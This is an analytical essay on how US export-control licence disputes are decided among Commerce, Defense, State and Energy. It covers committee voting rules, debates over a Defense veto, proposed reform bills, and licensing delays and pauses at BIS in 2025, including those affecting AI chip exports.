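The committees are much older than Clinton's order. The Secretary of Commerce created the ACEP on October 5, 1950, to get advice from other departments on export controls, according to the Department of Commerce's *Interagency Committee Consultation on Export Controls* (1971). President Richard Nixon created the EARB in June 1970, with only Commerce, State and Defense as members, to replace a similar board from 1961. By 1971 the ACEP had eleven members, including the Agriculture Department and NASA, and the OC was its subcommittee that reviewed cases first.

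In 1971 the OC's chair could normally only make a recommendation to an Assistant Secretary of Commerce. If any department's representative objected, the Assistant Secretary generally had to send the matter up to the ACEP. The ACEP was also advisory. If one of its members objected to its chair's recommendation, the Secretary normally either sent the matter back or passed it to the EARB.

Clinton's order gave the other departments more power at the higher levels, where a majority can now overrule Commerce. But it also made those levels harder to reach. In 1971 an objection at the OC was usually enough to move a case up. Now the chair's decision becomes final unless a senior official appeals within five days.

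The order doesn't explain why the chair should decide alone. Kim's understanding is that this arrangement was meant to keep the first decision away from politics. The officials at the OC are civil servants who are supposed to agree on the facts and apply the existing regulations and written policy. The chair then rules roughly as a judge would. If a department thinks the policy is wrong, it should try to change the regulations rather than seek an exception in one case. Kim said a second purpose was to prevent any single department from dominating.

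This defense is reasonable when the policy is clear. If the rules presume denial for a certain buyer and the applicant offers no good reason for an exception, it shouldn't matter much who the chair is. The defense is weaker when the policy is vague, because the chair then has to make a policy choice. Kim acknowledged that this happened with two of the most important Chinese technology companies. After BIS restricted exports of lower-level technology to Huawei in 2019 and to the chipmaker SMIC in 2020, the rules "did not clearly delineate what should be approved or denied," and the OC and ACEP had to handle a large number of these disputes.

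Another difficulty is that the chair belongs to Commerce. A House committee report complained that Commerce was abusing its double role as chair and member to override other departments, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach to Preventing PRC Access*. Kim responded to this kind of criticism by saying that the chair departed from Defense's recommendation only when the facts didn't support it or it didn't meet the regulatory requirements for a denial. But the chair judges whether a recommendation meets those tests, so her response doesn't settle whether the chair judged correctly.

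### The cases that the OC decides by majority

Clinton's order makes two exceptions to the chair's power. The OC decides by majority vote when a case involves commercial communications satellites or "hot-section" technologies, which are for developing, producing and overhauling the hottest parts of commercial aircraft engines. The exceptions cover only items that moved from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's list after the order. The order gives no reason for them, but perhaps the other departments wanted to keep some control over items that the government had previously treated as military.

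BIS's dispute procedures in Part 750 don't mention these exceptions, so an exporter who read only those procedures would think the chair decides every case at this level. The order also gives the Justice Department a seat on all three committees in disputes over certain encryption products that were once on the munitions list. ACEP then has five votes, so it can't tie when every member votes.

In 2018 Congress added a third category. Under the U.S. Code's *Review of interagency dispute resolution process*, a provision of ECRA, matters relating to hot-section technology, commercial communications satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology may be decided by majority vote" at the OC. Kim took this to mean that the OC *would* decide such cases by vote. But "may" normally expresses permission, and the provision doesn't specify who chooses whether to hold a vote. An amendment that a member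 of Congress proposed in June 2026, *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process*, would replace "may" with "shall," which suggests that its drafters think the current text makes a vote optional.

### Whether AI chips count as an emerging technology

The provision on voting doesn't define "emerging technology". If the phrase has its ordinary meaning, it surely covers advanced AI chips, and the OC could vote on almost every important chip dispute.

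But ECRA also uses the phrase more specifically in section 1758, which sets up a process for Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. BIS must let the public comment on the controls. GAO found that BIS calls the technologies identified through this process "Section 1758 technologies." Since Congress used the same phrase in both places, the more natural reading is that the voting provision covers the technologies identified under section 1758.

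On that reading, the AI chips and chipmaking tools that BIS began to control in October 2022 are not covered. By the end of September 2023, BIS had identified 46 technologies under section 1758. It had controlled 45 of them together with other countries and one unilaterally, and the unilateral control expired in January 2023. The October 2022 controls were also unilateral, but they were still in force after January 2023, so they can't be among the 46. BIS reported only that its section 1758 research "aided in" developing the October 2022 controls.

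So the chair, not a majority, would decide an OC dispute over an AI chip or a tool that needs a license because of the October 2022 rules. But the 45 multilateral controls may include narrower chip-related items, such as particular kinds of design software, and the OC could vote on those. BIS may also have identified more technologies since September 2023, and a department could argue that "matters relating to" emerging technology covers more than the items BIS has formally identified.

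Members of Congress who support a change have also assumed that ordinary licenses for China don't go to a vote. According to the Congressional Record (2024), the sponsor of one bill argued in a March 2024 House debate that it would put these licenses on the same level as those for satellites and jet engines. The *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026) would amend the same part of ECRA.

### How many cases reach each level

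Kim wrote that about 1 percent of all applications traditionally went to the OC and departments appealed 5 to 10 percent of the OC's decisions to the ACEP. Counts in BIS's *FY 2022 Annual Report* and its FY 2023 report roughly match her figures.

| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 40,765 | 37,943 |
| Cases the OC reviewed | 446 | 614 |
| OC cases as a share of applications | 1.1% | 1.6% |
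| Cases that went on to the ACEP | 33 | 45 |
| ACEP cases as a share of OC cases | 7.4% | 7.3% |

About one application in 840 reached the ACEP in fiscal 2023. BIS gives no EARB count alongside these figures, and the main text of its fiscal 2025 report has no counts for any of the committees.

The OC's caseload rose by 38 percent between the two years, although the number of applications fell by 7 percent. The October 2022 chip controls took effect at the start of fiscal 2023 and may have contributed. But BIS also issued 15 rules on Russia, Belarus and Iran that year, and the reports don't break down the disputes by country or product. According to Kim, cases usually reach the OC because they raise a new issue, involve a party that worries one of the departments, depend on a disputed reading of the regulations, or follow inconsistent decisions on similar applications. New controls of any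 kind would probably produce more such cases.

Disputes could be much more common among applications for China than these percentages suggest. But Commerce's inspector general counted about 4,800 decided applications involving China per year from fiscal 2018 to 2022. Even if all 446 OC cases in fiscal 2022 had concerned China, only about one in ten applications for China would have reached the committee. The rate could be higher for AI chips and advanced tools, which are a small part of the trade these applications cover.

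The low number of appeals has two competing explanations. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the House committee behind the critical report, blamed the five-day deadlines, according to AJOT's *Key Republican slams lax enforcement of China tech trade curbs*. On this view, departments often disagree with the chair but don't have time to get a senior official to sign an appeal. But Kim wrote that the vast majority of the chair's decisions in recent years had followed unanimous recommendations. The departments had presumably settled their differences at the committee and had nothing left to appeal. GAO's audit makes this plausible, since some officials told GAO they had recommended denial mainly to get more information.

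The most useful figure would be the number of cases in which the chair overruled at least one department. If that number was 60 of the 614 cases in fiscal 2023, departments appealed most of the decisions they had lost. If it was 400, they accepted nearly nine out of ten, and the short deadline would be a more likely cause. According to Kelley Drye's summary, the House report found that decisions without consensus rose by 60 percent over fiscal years 2017 to 2019, but that increase alone doesn't show how common they were.

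## Whether any department holds a veto

A department has a formal veto over export licenses if the rules let it block a license on its own. It has a practical veto if it lacks that formal power but can still block a license, for example by never completing a step the license depends on.

No reviewing department has a formal veto. Defense, State or Energy can recommend denial, but the chair of the Operating Committee can approve the license anyway, and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP) and the Export Administration Review Board decide by majority vote. A department that loses at every level can appeal to the president, who may also approve the license. Commerce has no formal veto either, because the other three departments can outvote it at the ACEP.

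A tie at the ACEP leaves the chair's decision standing, so Defense needs the vote of one other member to preserve a license denial and of two others to overturn an approval.

Representative Susan Wild, however, said in a March 2024 House debate that any of the four departments can "individually block" an approval or a denial by escalating it, according to the Congressional Record. Escalation to the ACEP or the EARB can block a decision only temporarily, because both have deadlines. The president has no deadline, so a Secretary of Defense who escalated a case to the president could hold up the license until the president decided.

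### Where the rules require unanimity

The same departments come closer to a formal veto in the End-User Review Committee (ERC), which Commerce chairs. The ERC decides which companies are on the Entity List and which foreign sites are validated end-users (VEUs), which can receive named items without a separate license for each shipment. It doesn't decide license applications. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury joins "where appropriate" for the Entity List.

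The voting rules for the Entity List are in Supplement No. 5 to Part 744 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and those for VEUs are in Supplement No. 9 to Part 748.

| Decision | Vote required |
|---|---|
| Add a company to the Entity List | Majority |
| Remove a company from the Entity List or modify its entry | Unanimous |
| Approve a VEU or add items that it may receive | Unanimous |
| Remove a VEU or some of its items | Majority |

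One department can therefore block most decisions that would make exports easier, but it can't block a new listing. It may also be able to block stricter terms for an existing entry, because the word "modify" can cover those too. If Defense wanted to replace case-by-case review with a presumption of denial for a chipmaker already on the list, a literal reading of the rule would let Energy alone defeat the change in the ERC.

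Even this veto can be overturned, because a department that dislikes the result can appeal to the ACEP, the EARB and the president, as in a license dispute. The Entity List rule allows the ACEP and the EARB to change the list without unanimity. If three departments want to remove a company and Defense refuses, they can outvote it on appeal. Ties are also handled differently than in license cases, because a committee that can't reach a majority on an Entity List matter by its deadline must pass it to the next level.

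Commerce has some additional power over the Entity List because it chairs the ERC. Any member can propose a change by sending it to the chair, and the ERC must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. But the rule sets no deadline for circulating it. In its review of BIS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) maintained that only the chair can bring a listing to a vote. If so, Commerce can keep a company off the list by not circulating the proposal, even when it would lose the vote. In April 2026, the committee voted 44–0 for a bill to speed up the ERC's handling of such proposals, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

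Exporters can apply for licenses to supply a company on the Entity List. Those applications go through the ordinary procedure, in which no decision has to be unanimous, so a department's power to keep the company on the list doesn't let it block a license alone.

### The argument for a Defense veto

Critics of BIS rarely ask for a literal Defense veto, but their complaints can be put together into an argument for one:

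1. Defense is the best judge of whether an export would help a foreign military.
2. The OC's chair often overrules Defense's objections.
3. The licenses that BIS issues over those objections harm US security.
4. Therefore, Defense should be able to block a license by itself.

Much of the material for this argument comes from Steve Coonen, who worked for nearly 14 years at the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews technology exports. He was its senior foreign affairs adviser for China when he resigned in protest in 2021. He made his case in written testimony to a House committee, *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies* (2023).

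The House Foreign Affairs Committee's review, which McCaul released in December 2023, makes many of the same points. The committee's announcement, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), includes the charge that BIS "routinely ignores" important input from the other departments. The review draws "extensively" on Coonen's work, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*, so it isn't independent confirmation of his views. But it contains figures from BIS on the OC's decisions, which are better evidence than either side's general claims.

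### Does Defense judge the military risk best?

The Defense Department is probably the best judge of what a given chip or machine could do for an army. Kim also describes this as its specialty.

For an AI chip, though, the harder question is often whether a Chinese buyer would pass it to the military, and Coonen himself doubts that anyone in the US government can tell. US officials have only 180 days after a shipment to request a check in China, compared with up to five years elsewhere. He says even the intelligence agencies struggle to trace Chinese companies' links to the military. He concludes that the United States should deny most or all dual-use exports to China until it agrees to better checks.

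That may be the right policy, but it is a judgment about how much risk to accept when nobody knows what the buyer will do, and Defense's engineers have no special expertise in that. The judgment would also apply to nearly every application for China, so it amounts to a new license review policy. Kim said departments with such views should get the regulations changed.

Another weakness is that a veto matters only if the officials who hold it want to use it, and Coonen also criticized his own department. In his testimony, he wrote that BIS removed Defense's license conditions "with no push back from DoD leaders," and that those leaders accepted earlier approvals as a reason for new ones. The author note in Coonen's *U.S. Technologies and the Emboldening of China* attributes his resignation to Defense's "repeated failures" to defend security priorities. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Completely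 Failing' to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023) attributes it to "willful blindness" at BIS, and he may well have had both reasons.

In one case the House Foreign Affairs Committee describes, a Defense veto would have made no difference because Defense wanted the license approved. An exporter had applied to supply controlled technology to a company on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the export was unrelated to the reason for the listing. State was worried about the transfer, but BIS issued the license despite the presumption of denial. The committee's staff heard about the case from unnamed sources, and a single case doesn't show how often Defense favors approval.

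### How often the chair overrules a department

BIS gave the House committee figures for three fiscal years. A decision "without consensus" is one that at least one department opposed.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to the OC | 336 | 326 | 380 |
| Decisions without consensus | 112 | 121 | 179 |
| Of these, approved | 66 | 66 | 123 |
| Of these, denied | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Of these, returned without action | 0 | 6 | 9 |
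| Decisions against the majority of departments | 18 | 19 | 23 |
| Cases that went on to the ACEP | 17 | 26 | 18 |

(The outcomes for 2018 add up to one fewer than the total.)

In those three years, 412 of 1,042 cases, or 40 percent, ended without consensus, and in 2019 only 53 percent reached it. This is hard to reconcile with Kim's statement, in her article for Bass, Berry & Sims, that the "vast majority" of the chair's decisions in recent years followed unanimous recommendations. She wrote in October 2021 and may have meant later years, but she also says those years brought a massive number of disputes over Huawei, SMIC and Chinese military users.

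Some of the critics' claims are less accurate than Kim's. Representative Rich McCormick told the House in 2024 that "60 percent of the time" the chair had ignored everybody else's objections. The 60 percent figure was the growth in decisions without consensus from 2017 to 2019. In 2019 the chair went against the majority in 23 of 380 cases, or 6 percent. The House review states that the chair seems to have sided with a single department "more than 10 percent of the time," which is correct only as a share of the decisions without consensus.

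The figures limit how often the chair can have overruled a Defense objection to a license, although they don't identify the departments that lost. In 141 of the 412 cases, the chair denied the license, so the losing department had presumably wanted to approve it. Defense can have lost an objection to a license only in the 255 approvals, or about 85 a year. Some of those must have involved an objection from State or Energy alone, or a disagreement about a condition. BIS's licensing officers decided about 38,000 applications a year around that time, so the chair overruled Defense in at most a tiny share of all applications, though possibly in a large share of the contested ones.

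The trend supports the critics more than the totals do. Approvals without consensus rose from 66 in 2018 to 123 in 2019, while denials without consensus hardly changed. The chair became much more likely to approve a license that another department opposed. The cases may have changed, for example with the first disputes over Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019, or the chair's attitude may have changed.

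If Kim is right that Defense lost only when its objections lacked factual or legal support, the number of defeats doesn't matter. But she chaired the committee in all three of these years, so she was defending her own decisions. Neither she nor the House committee describes enough individual cases for an outsider to judge them.

Departments also accepted most of their defeats. They took 61 cases to the ACEP in three years, about one for every seven decisions without consensus. The House review attributes the low number to the five-day deadline and the extensive paperwork an appeal requires. The paperwork could plausibly deter appeals over complicated applications, such as one for several kinds of chipmaking tool. But an appeal also needs a senior official's support, and some of those officials may have thought the license wasn't worth contesting. Coonen's complaint about Defense's leaders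 suggests this happened at least sometimes. If so, those leaders might not have used a veto either.

### Whether the licenses did harm

The House review and Coonen both list cases in which American technology reached Chinese weapons programs. Both describe American software or chips that helped China develop hypersonic missiles, and the review also mentions Intel and Nvidia chips at China's top nuclear weapons laboratory.

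Several of these examples are poor evidence for a Defense veto over licenses, because no license was involved and Defense would have had no application to veto. Coonen cites CSET research that found most of the AI chips the Chinese military was buying were graphics processors that weren't on the Commerce Control List, so exporters didn't need a license to send them to most buyers in China. He says the same of a software package that reportedly helped the hypersonics program.

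These cases are better evidence of a problem with how the government decides what needs a license. BIS has more control over that than any department has over a license application. According to Coonen, the other departments can propose new controls, but Commerce must agree to any that the United States would impose alone. This gives Commerce a practical veto over new controls, although the White House can override it. The other departments also cannot appeal BIS's decisions on how to classify a product. If BIS finds that a tool isn't on the control list, the exporter may not have to apply for a license, and Defense would then never see the sale. Officials familiar with the process told the House committee's staff that BIS routinely ignored other departments' advice on classification.

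Coonen's best argument about licenses themselves is that approvals set precedents. He puts the approval rate for militarily useful technology going to China at over 91 percent. Defenders of the system reply that companies don't apply for licenses they know they can't get. Coonen accepts this but thinks it overlooks that companies apply to export something slightly more advanced each time, and that officials treat each approval as a reason for the next. One wrong decision could then lead to many more, so even a few overruled objections could do serious harm.

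GAO's audit gives this some support, because GAO found Defense officials searching old licenses for precedents. But Coonen doesn't trace a first bad approval through later licenses to a harm, and no public record links a license approved over Defense's objection to later military use of the item. The claim that these licenses harm US security could be true, but nobody has shown it publicly.

### Would a veto follow?

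Even if Defense judges the risk best and often loses disputes in which it is right, a veto is justified only if the harm from bad approvals outweighs the cost of bad denials. Coonen argues that this cost is small. Licensed exports of militarily useful technology to China were worth $1.1 billion in 2022, or 0.7 percent of all US exports there. But that figure is a poor guide to the cost of blocking chip sales now, because advanced AI chips came under the licensing system only in October 2022.

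A veto would also weaken the requirement to give reasons, because Defense would have little incentive to explain itself well if it could stop a license whatever it wrote. State could use the same argument from expertise to demand a veto over foreign policy harm, and Energy could use it to demand one over nuclear risks. If all three departments had a veto, every contested license would need unanimous support, as VEU approvals do in the ERC.

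Coonen's own proposal is more moderate. According to the House review, he would have the OC decide all licenses by majority vote, treat a two-to-two vote as a denial, and make a majority vote for denial final, with no appeal to the ACEP. Defense would still need another department's vote to block a license, and Energy and State could together block a license that Defense supported.

A veto over other departments would do little to stop a sale the president wants, since the Secretary of Defense serves under the president. Objections to Nvidia's H200 sales were reportedly overridden, which suggests how limited a department's power is in such cases.

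### Attempts to change the voting rule

Congress probably came closest to considering a veto for each department in 2021, when members of the House proposed an amendment on the OC while considering the annual defense bill and the EAGLE Act, a bill on competition with China. Kim wrote that the amendment would "allow the viewpoint of any one agency to dominate the process." She cited the Republican substitute for the EAGLE Act, which McCaul offered in committee. His speech, printed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Offers Amendments to the EAGLE Act*, covered the Entity List and chipmaking equipment but didn't mention the OC. The committee instead passed the Democrats' bill by 26 to 20 with no Republican votes, as Zengerle reported in *U.S. House committee advances China bill without Republican backing* (2021).

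According to Kim, the amendment on the OC did not pass. She opposed it and didn't quote its wording, so it is unclear from her article whether it would have given each department an actual veto or only more influence.

Later bills have proposed majority voting instead. McCormick introduced one in December 2023. The House passed it on March 19, 2024, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. The Lobby News' *H.R. 6602* lists no further action. In March 2026 he reintroduced the same text as the Export Dispute Resolution Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 44–0 the following month. In June he offered it as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

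The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives would require the OC to decide by majority vote any case involving Russia or a country under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China. It would also require a vote on technologies for which voting is now optional. If there were no majority, the chair would decide.

This rule would end the chair's power to side with one department against the other three, but it would not give Defense a veto. If Defense and Energy opposed a license that Commerce and State supported, the chair would still decide. Even if the rule had applied to every country and every department had voted as it did, it would have changed at most 60 of the 1,042 OC decisions from 2017 to 2019. Coonen's rule that a tie means denial could have changed many more, depending on how many approvals followed an even split.

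Three departments that agree can already win by appealing to the ACEP. McCormick's bill would mainly move the burden of appealing from those three to the department they outvoted. That could matter if McCaul is right that the five-day deadline discourages appeals. Wild supported the 2024 bill because she expected fewer appeals if the chair could settle two-to-two splits, but the chair already settles those, and the bill leaves the right to appeal in place.

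Another 2026 bill, H.R. 8036, concerns BIS's control over the rules. According to CongressDocket, it would let the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy send proposed export control rules to the EARB, which would have to accept or reject each one within 30 days, or 60 if a member needed more information. This would give the departments a way around Commerce when they wanted a new control, so it fits Coonen's examples better than a change in the OC's voting does. It was also much more divisive, with the committee approving it by only 25 to 19.

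### A veto inside Commerce

In 2023, critics mostly worried that Commerce approved too many licenses. Since 2025, however, the clearest practical veto over licenses has reportedly belonged to a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS.

In a 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which appears in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, several people familiar with the matter said that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. They said he now has a computer system that speeds up these checks and lets him block any license. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day, many of them routine, and Kessler's predecessors rarely got involved in individual ones. Some of the sources also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick often demanded the final word and had delayed chip licenses.

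Bloomberg spoke to more than twenty people, all anonymous, for the whole investigation. Having that many sources makes the account stronger than one based on a single source, but many experienced staff had recently left BIS, and some of the sources may have resented the new management.

Commerce's spokespeople declined to comment. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, said BIS was taking a "nimble and hands-on approach" and that the government no longer rubber-stamped decisions with serious security implications. A person familiar with BIS's operations called the claims about Lutnick false. This person acknowledged that the administration had taken more control of BIS's work but denied that this had caused a backlog. In Bloomberg's account, neither Desai nor this person specifically denied that Kessler could block any license.

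The administration has a reasonable argument for close supervision, especially if it believes that BIS approved too much under earlier leaders. Nazak Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of BIS's under secretary in Trump's first term, praised Kessler to Bloomberg for taking national security seriously. She and Coonen had earlier recommended that BIS adopt a policy or presumption of denial for all national-security-controlled items going to China.

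As Bloomberg noted, the regulations make the Under Secretary responsible for deciding license appeals but give the post no defined role in other license decisions. Kessler's reviews may still be lawful, because Part 750 gives BIS the power to decide licenses and the head of an agency can normally supervise its staff.

If the reviewing departments all supported a license, Under Secretary Kessler could still block it by withholding his approval, because they would have no decision to appeal. If BIS formally recommended denial instead, the disagreement would go to the OC. If the OC's chair sided with BIS, the other departments could then outvote Commerce at the ACEP. If BIS did deny the license, the applicant's appeal would go to Kessler, who had blocked it.

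Kessler can block a license by himself, but he can't properly approve one over a valid objection from Defense, because the case still has to go to the OC. According to Bloomberg's sources, he tells companies that complain about delays to call him to get a license approved. Under the rules, that could work only if no department still objected.

No published rule sets a deadline for Kessler's review or requires him to tell the other departments why he is blocking a license, though they must give reasons when they object to one.

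## Delay and how it differs from denial

A denial is a decision to refuse a license, while a delay is time an application spends waiting for a decision. The exporter can't ship the goods in either case, but after a denial it is entitled to BIS's reasons and can appeal. While the application is pending, there is no decision to appeal.

*§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications*, the section of the Export Administration Regulations that sets the 90-day limit, doesn't require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell applicants why their cases are delayed. A House bill from April 2026 would require BIS to give applicants their application's status and the reasons for the delay if it hasn't decided within 120 days, according to congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*.

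Delay is also easier than denial for an official who wants to stop a sale. The official can leave an application on hold without writing anything, but has to justify a recommendation to deny it, which other departments can contest.

The 90-day limit may not prevent long delays. Much of the time an application spends pending may not count toward it, and section 750.4 doesn't grant the license automatically or set a penalty when a review exceeds the limit.

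### What the 90 days leave out

| Event | When the time doesn't count |
|---|---|
| The applicant agrees to a delay | While the applicant supplies information, answers questions, considers proposed conditions, or renegotiates the deal after BIS announces that it intends to deny the license |
| Pre-license check of the foreign buyer | If officials request the check within five days of deciding they need it, and report the analysis within five days |
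| Assurances from a foreign government about the end use | If BIS would otherwise reject the application, and Commerce and State meet short deadlines for requesting the assurances and issuing the license |
| Consultation with other governments | If an international arrangement makes it a precondition for approval |
| Review by a multilateral export control group | If the group's rules require it |
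| Notice to Congress | For certain exports, including a 30-day wait for sensitive items going to Iran, North Korea or Syria |
| A reviewing department's request for missing information | From the request until the department receives the answer |

Satellite launches have a separate exclusion for security arrangements with the Defense Department.

The deadlines for a pre-license check apply to US officials' paperwork, not to the check itself. If the Chinese government refuses a visit for four months, those months don't count toward the deadlines.

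Suppose that on March 1 BIS registers an application to sell AI chips to a Chinese internet company. Defense asks which data centers will house the chips, a US officer has to wait to visit the buyer, and BIS then proposes limiting the quantity.

| Dates | What happens | Days elapsed | Days counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 to March 20 | BIS refers the case, and Defense reads it and asks its question | 19 | 19 |
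| March 20 to May 19 | The exporter gets the answer from the buyer | 60 | 0 |
| May 19 to June 8 | The departments finish their recommendations | 20 | 20 |
| June 8 to October 6 | The officer carries out the pre-license check | 120 | 0 |
| October 6 to November 5 | The exporter agrees to a delay while it considers the quantity limit | 30 | 0 |
| November 5 to November 15 | BIS issues the license | 10 | 10 |
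| Total | | 259 | 49 |

The exporter has waited more than eight months, but the government has used only 49 of its 90 days and could have waited until December 26. If BIS had taken six days to request the check, all 120 days of the check would count under a literal reading of the rule, and the application would have exceeded the 90-day limit.

The exclusion for an applicant's agreement gives the exporter less control than it appears to. An exporter may save time on the count by refusing to answer a question, but BIS can then return the application or move to deny it.

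Under section 750.4, delays caused by a policy review, a staff shortage, a government shutdown or a political appointee's review of the file count toward the 90-day limit. Some other delays don't, so an outsider who knows only that an application has been pending for six months can't tell whether BIS has broken the rule.

Pre-license checks can explain few of the recent delays, because BIS completed only 54 such checks worldwide in fiscal 2025 and processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025.

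### How BIS can delay a case

BIS has the most ways to delay an application because it handles the case at the beginning and the end. It can miss the nine-day deadline for referring the application to the other departments. Late referral remains an allegation, because no public record gives the dates of referrals. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports that companies have complained of long waits before BIS assigns a licensing officer.

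There is good evidence that BIS also puts applications on hold, although Section 750.4 has no such category. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) quoted a February 2025 message in which the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip companies' trade group, told members that licensing officers had put certain licenses in a "hold" status. The House bill would also require BIS to count the applications "on hold" in quarterly reports to Congress, according to Congress Docket.

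BIS may return an application without action when it can't correct deficiencies that are "crucial to processing." It has to identify them, so the exporter learns what to fix. But a resubmitted application counts as new, so if BIS returned one on day 80 and the exporter resubmitted it twelve days later, the case could take 182 days without breaking the 90-day limit. It would also probably appear in BIS's statistics as two applications that each took 90 days or less. There is no public evidence that BIS returns applications to gain time.

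BIS can also pause many applications at once, as it did in 2025.

### How departments and political leaders can delay a case

A reviewing department can delay a case by asking for missing information, which the rules clearly allow and which stops the count of days toward the deadline. Nobody publishes how often departments do this or how long the answers take. Ignoring a case doesn't delay it, because a department that misses its deadline is treated as having no objection.

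A department can also recommend denial to get information, as some officials told GAO they had done. The dispute process can then add as many as 51 days before the case reaches the president, who has no deadline. The State Department reportedly held up licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips.

The evidence about political leaders is weaker because most of it, including Bloomberg's account of Kessler's power to block licenses and Lutnick's demands to make the final decision, comes from anonymous sources. Several companies in the CSIS survey said applications for China seemed to be held at the final approval stage until BIS's leaders gave policy guidance. The CSIS commentary *Management Matters* describes a personal meeting between a senior company official and the Under Secretary as the "one reliable way to get action on a license." Some companies told CSIS they had hired law firms with personal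 connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of their applications.

These accounts are consistent with each other, but an applicant usually can't see why its case has stopped. A company may blame Kessler's office for a delay that began when the Defense Department objected.

In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Kessler personally reviewed applications and whether the Operating Committee and the ACEP were still meeting regularly (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She set a deadline of August 12 for answers. If the committees had stopped meeting, a disagreement between departments could hold up a license indefinitely, but her question isn't evidence that they had.

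### The pause in early 2025

BIS began pausing many reviews around February 5, 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office and ordered a review of export control policy. The law firm Buchanan reported in *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* that licensing officers had confirmed they had instructions to "hold without action" all new applications filed after that date. The firm also heard that some urgent cases might get through.

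BIS made no announcement. SIA told its members that, according to its sources, there was no "formal hold." The sources said that the acting Under Secretary, James Rockas, had asked to review licenses to make sure they fit the administration's policy, and that officers had put some on hold in the meantime. This account and Buchanan's can both be true, because an informal instruction could stop applications without a formal order.

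Two experienced export lawyers, Doug Jacobson and Kevin Wolf, knew of no earlier freeze on this scale. Wolf is also a former senior BIS official.

BIS resumed work on certain applications in late February, around the time the administration removed the official who was leading the policy review, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025) reported that BIS had lifted and reimposed the pause several times by June. Bloomberg's account in Transport Topics has stronger evidence than most that a pause was in effect in March. It relies on a person familiar with the matter and on photographs of a licensing officer's operating procedures, which Bloomberg's reporters examined.

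At a meeting with industry advisers in June 2025, Tim Mooney, a BIS official, said licenses were moving through the system but some were taking "a little bit longer." One adviser replied that they hadn't seen a license since January. Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said the process had "basically ground to a halt" over the previous six months.

*US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Marine Link, cites two sources who said thousands of applications were still waiting at the end of July. A US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Sean Stein, president of the US-China Business Council, a trade group, said licenses for chipmaking tools worth billions of dollars weren't moving. But BIS was still deciding some cases. Reuters' sources said some approvals continued, especially for allies, and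 a trade consultant who had filed about two dozen applications to send chipmaking tools to China received four denials in one day.

BIS almost certainly paused licenses in early 2025, because its own staff confirmed it to several lawyers. It is much less clear how many applications the pause covered and when it ended. At a staff meeting in February 2026, Kessler reportedly insisted that there was no pause, and some employees groaned. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that accounts of the meeting were false.

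### How much slower licensing became

SIA collected processing times from members such as Intel, AMD and ASML. In the first half of 2025, their licenses to export chips to allies, including Canada, Japan and Britain, took an average of 76 days. Bloomberg noted that this was about double BIS's average for fiscal 2023.

| Average time | Period | Applications covered |
|---|---|---|
| 38 days | Fiscal 2023 | All applications that BIS processed |
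| 60 days | Calendar 2024 | All applications that BIS processed |
| 62 days | Calendar 2025 | All applications that BIS processed |
| 76 days | First half of 2025 | Chip exports to allies by SIA members |

The comparison between 76 and 38 days doesn't show that chip licenses took twice as long as before, because the 38-day average covers every industry and destination, including military items and firearms. The chip exports to allies that need a license may also be unusually hard cases. According to the person familiar with BIS's operations, these exports need a license only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, SIA's figures exclude most ordinary chip sales to Canada or Japan. A fair comparison would need the same companies' times for the same kinds of exports in 2023, which SIA's reported figures don't include.

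BIS's own averages are better evidence of a general slowdown, but they put nearly all of it before Trump returned to office, earlier than the usual account does. Warren's letter compares the 62-day average for 2025 with the 38-day average for fiscal 2023. By BIS's figures, the average had already reached 60 days in 2024. Outsiders can't easily check the 2024 figure, because it comes from the present leadership, and Warren was still asking for that year's annual report in July 2026.

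The 2025 average could also miss long delays because it covers only applications that BIS finished processing. If BIS decided 90 simple applications in 40 days each and left ten applications for China pending all year, its average would be 40 days. BIS also doesn't explain whether its average excludes the time that the 90-day rule doesn't count. BIS's annual report doesn't give the number or age of pending applications, which would show more about delay than the average does.

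### Why BIS processed fewer applications

Bloomberg's sources said the number of licenses BIS processed fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025. BIS's total of about 30,500 was 20 percent below its fiscal 2023 total. Both percentages could be right if BIS processed about 40,700 licenses in 2024.

The person familiar with BIS's operations attributed the drop partly to a 43-day government shutdown and partly to a 15 percent fall in applications. The person denied that closer control by the administration had caused a backlog. In its annual report, BIS described its processing as expeditious and also cited the shutdown.

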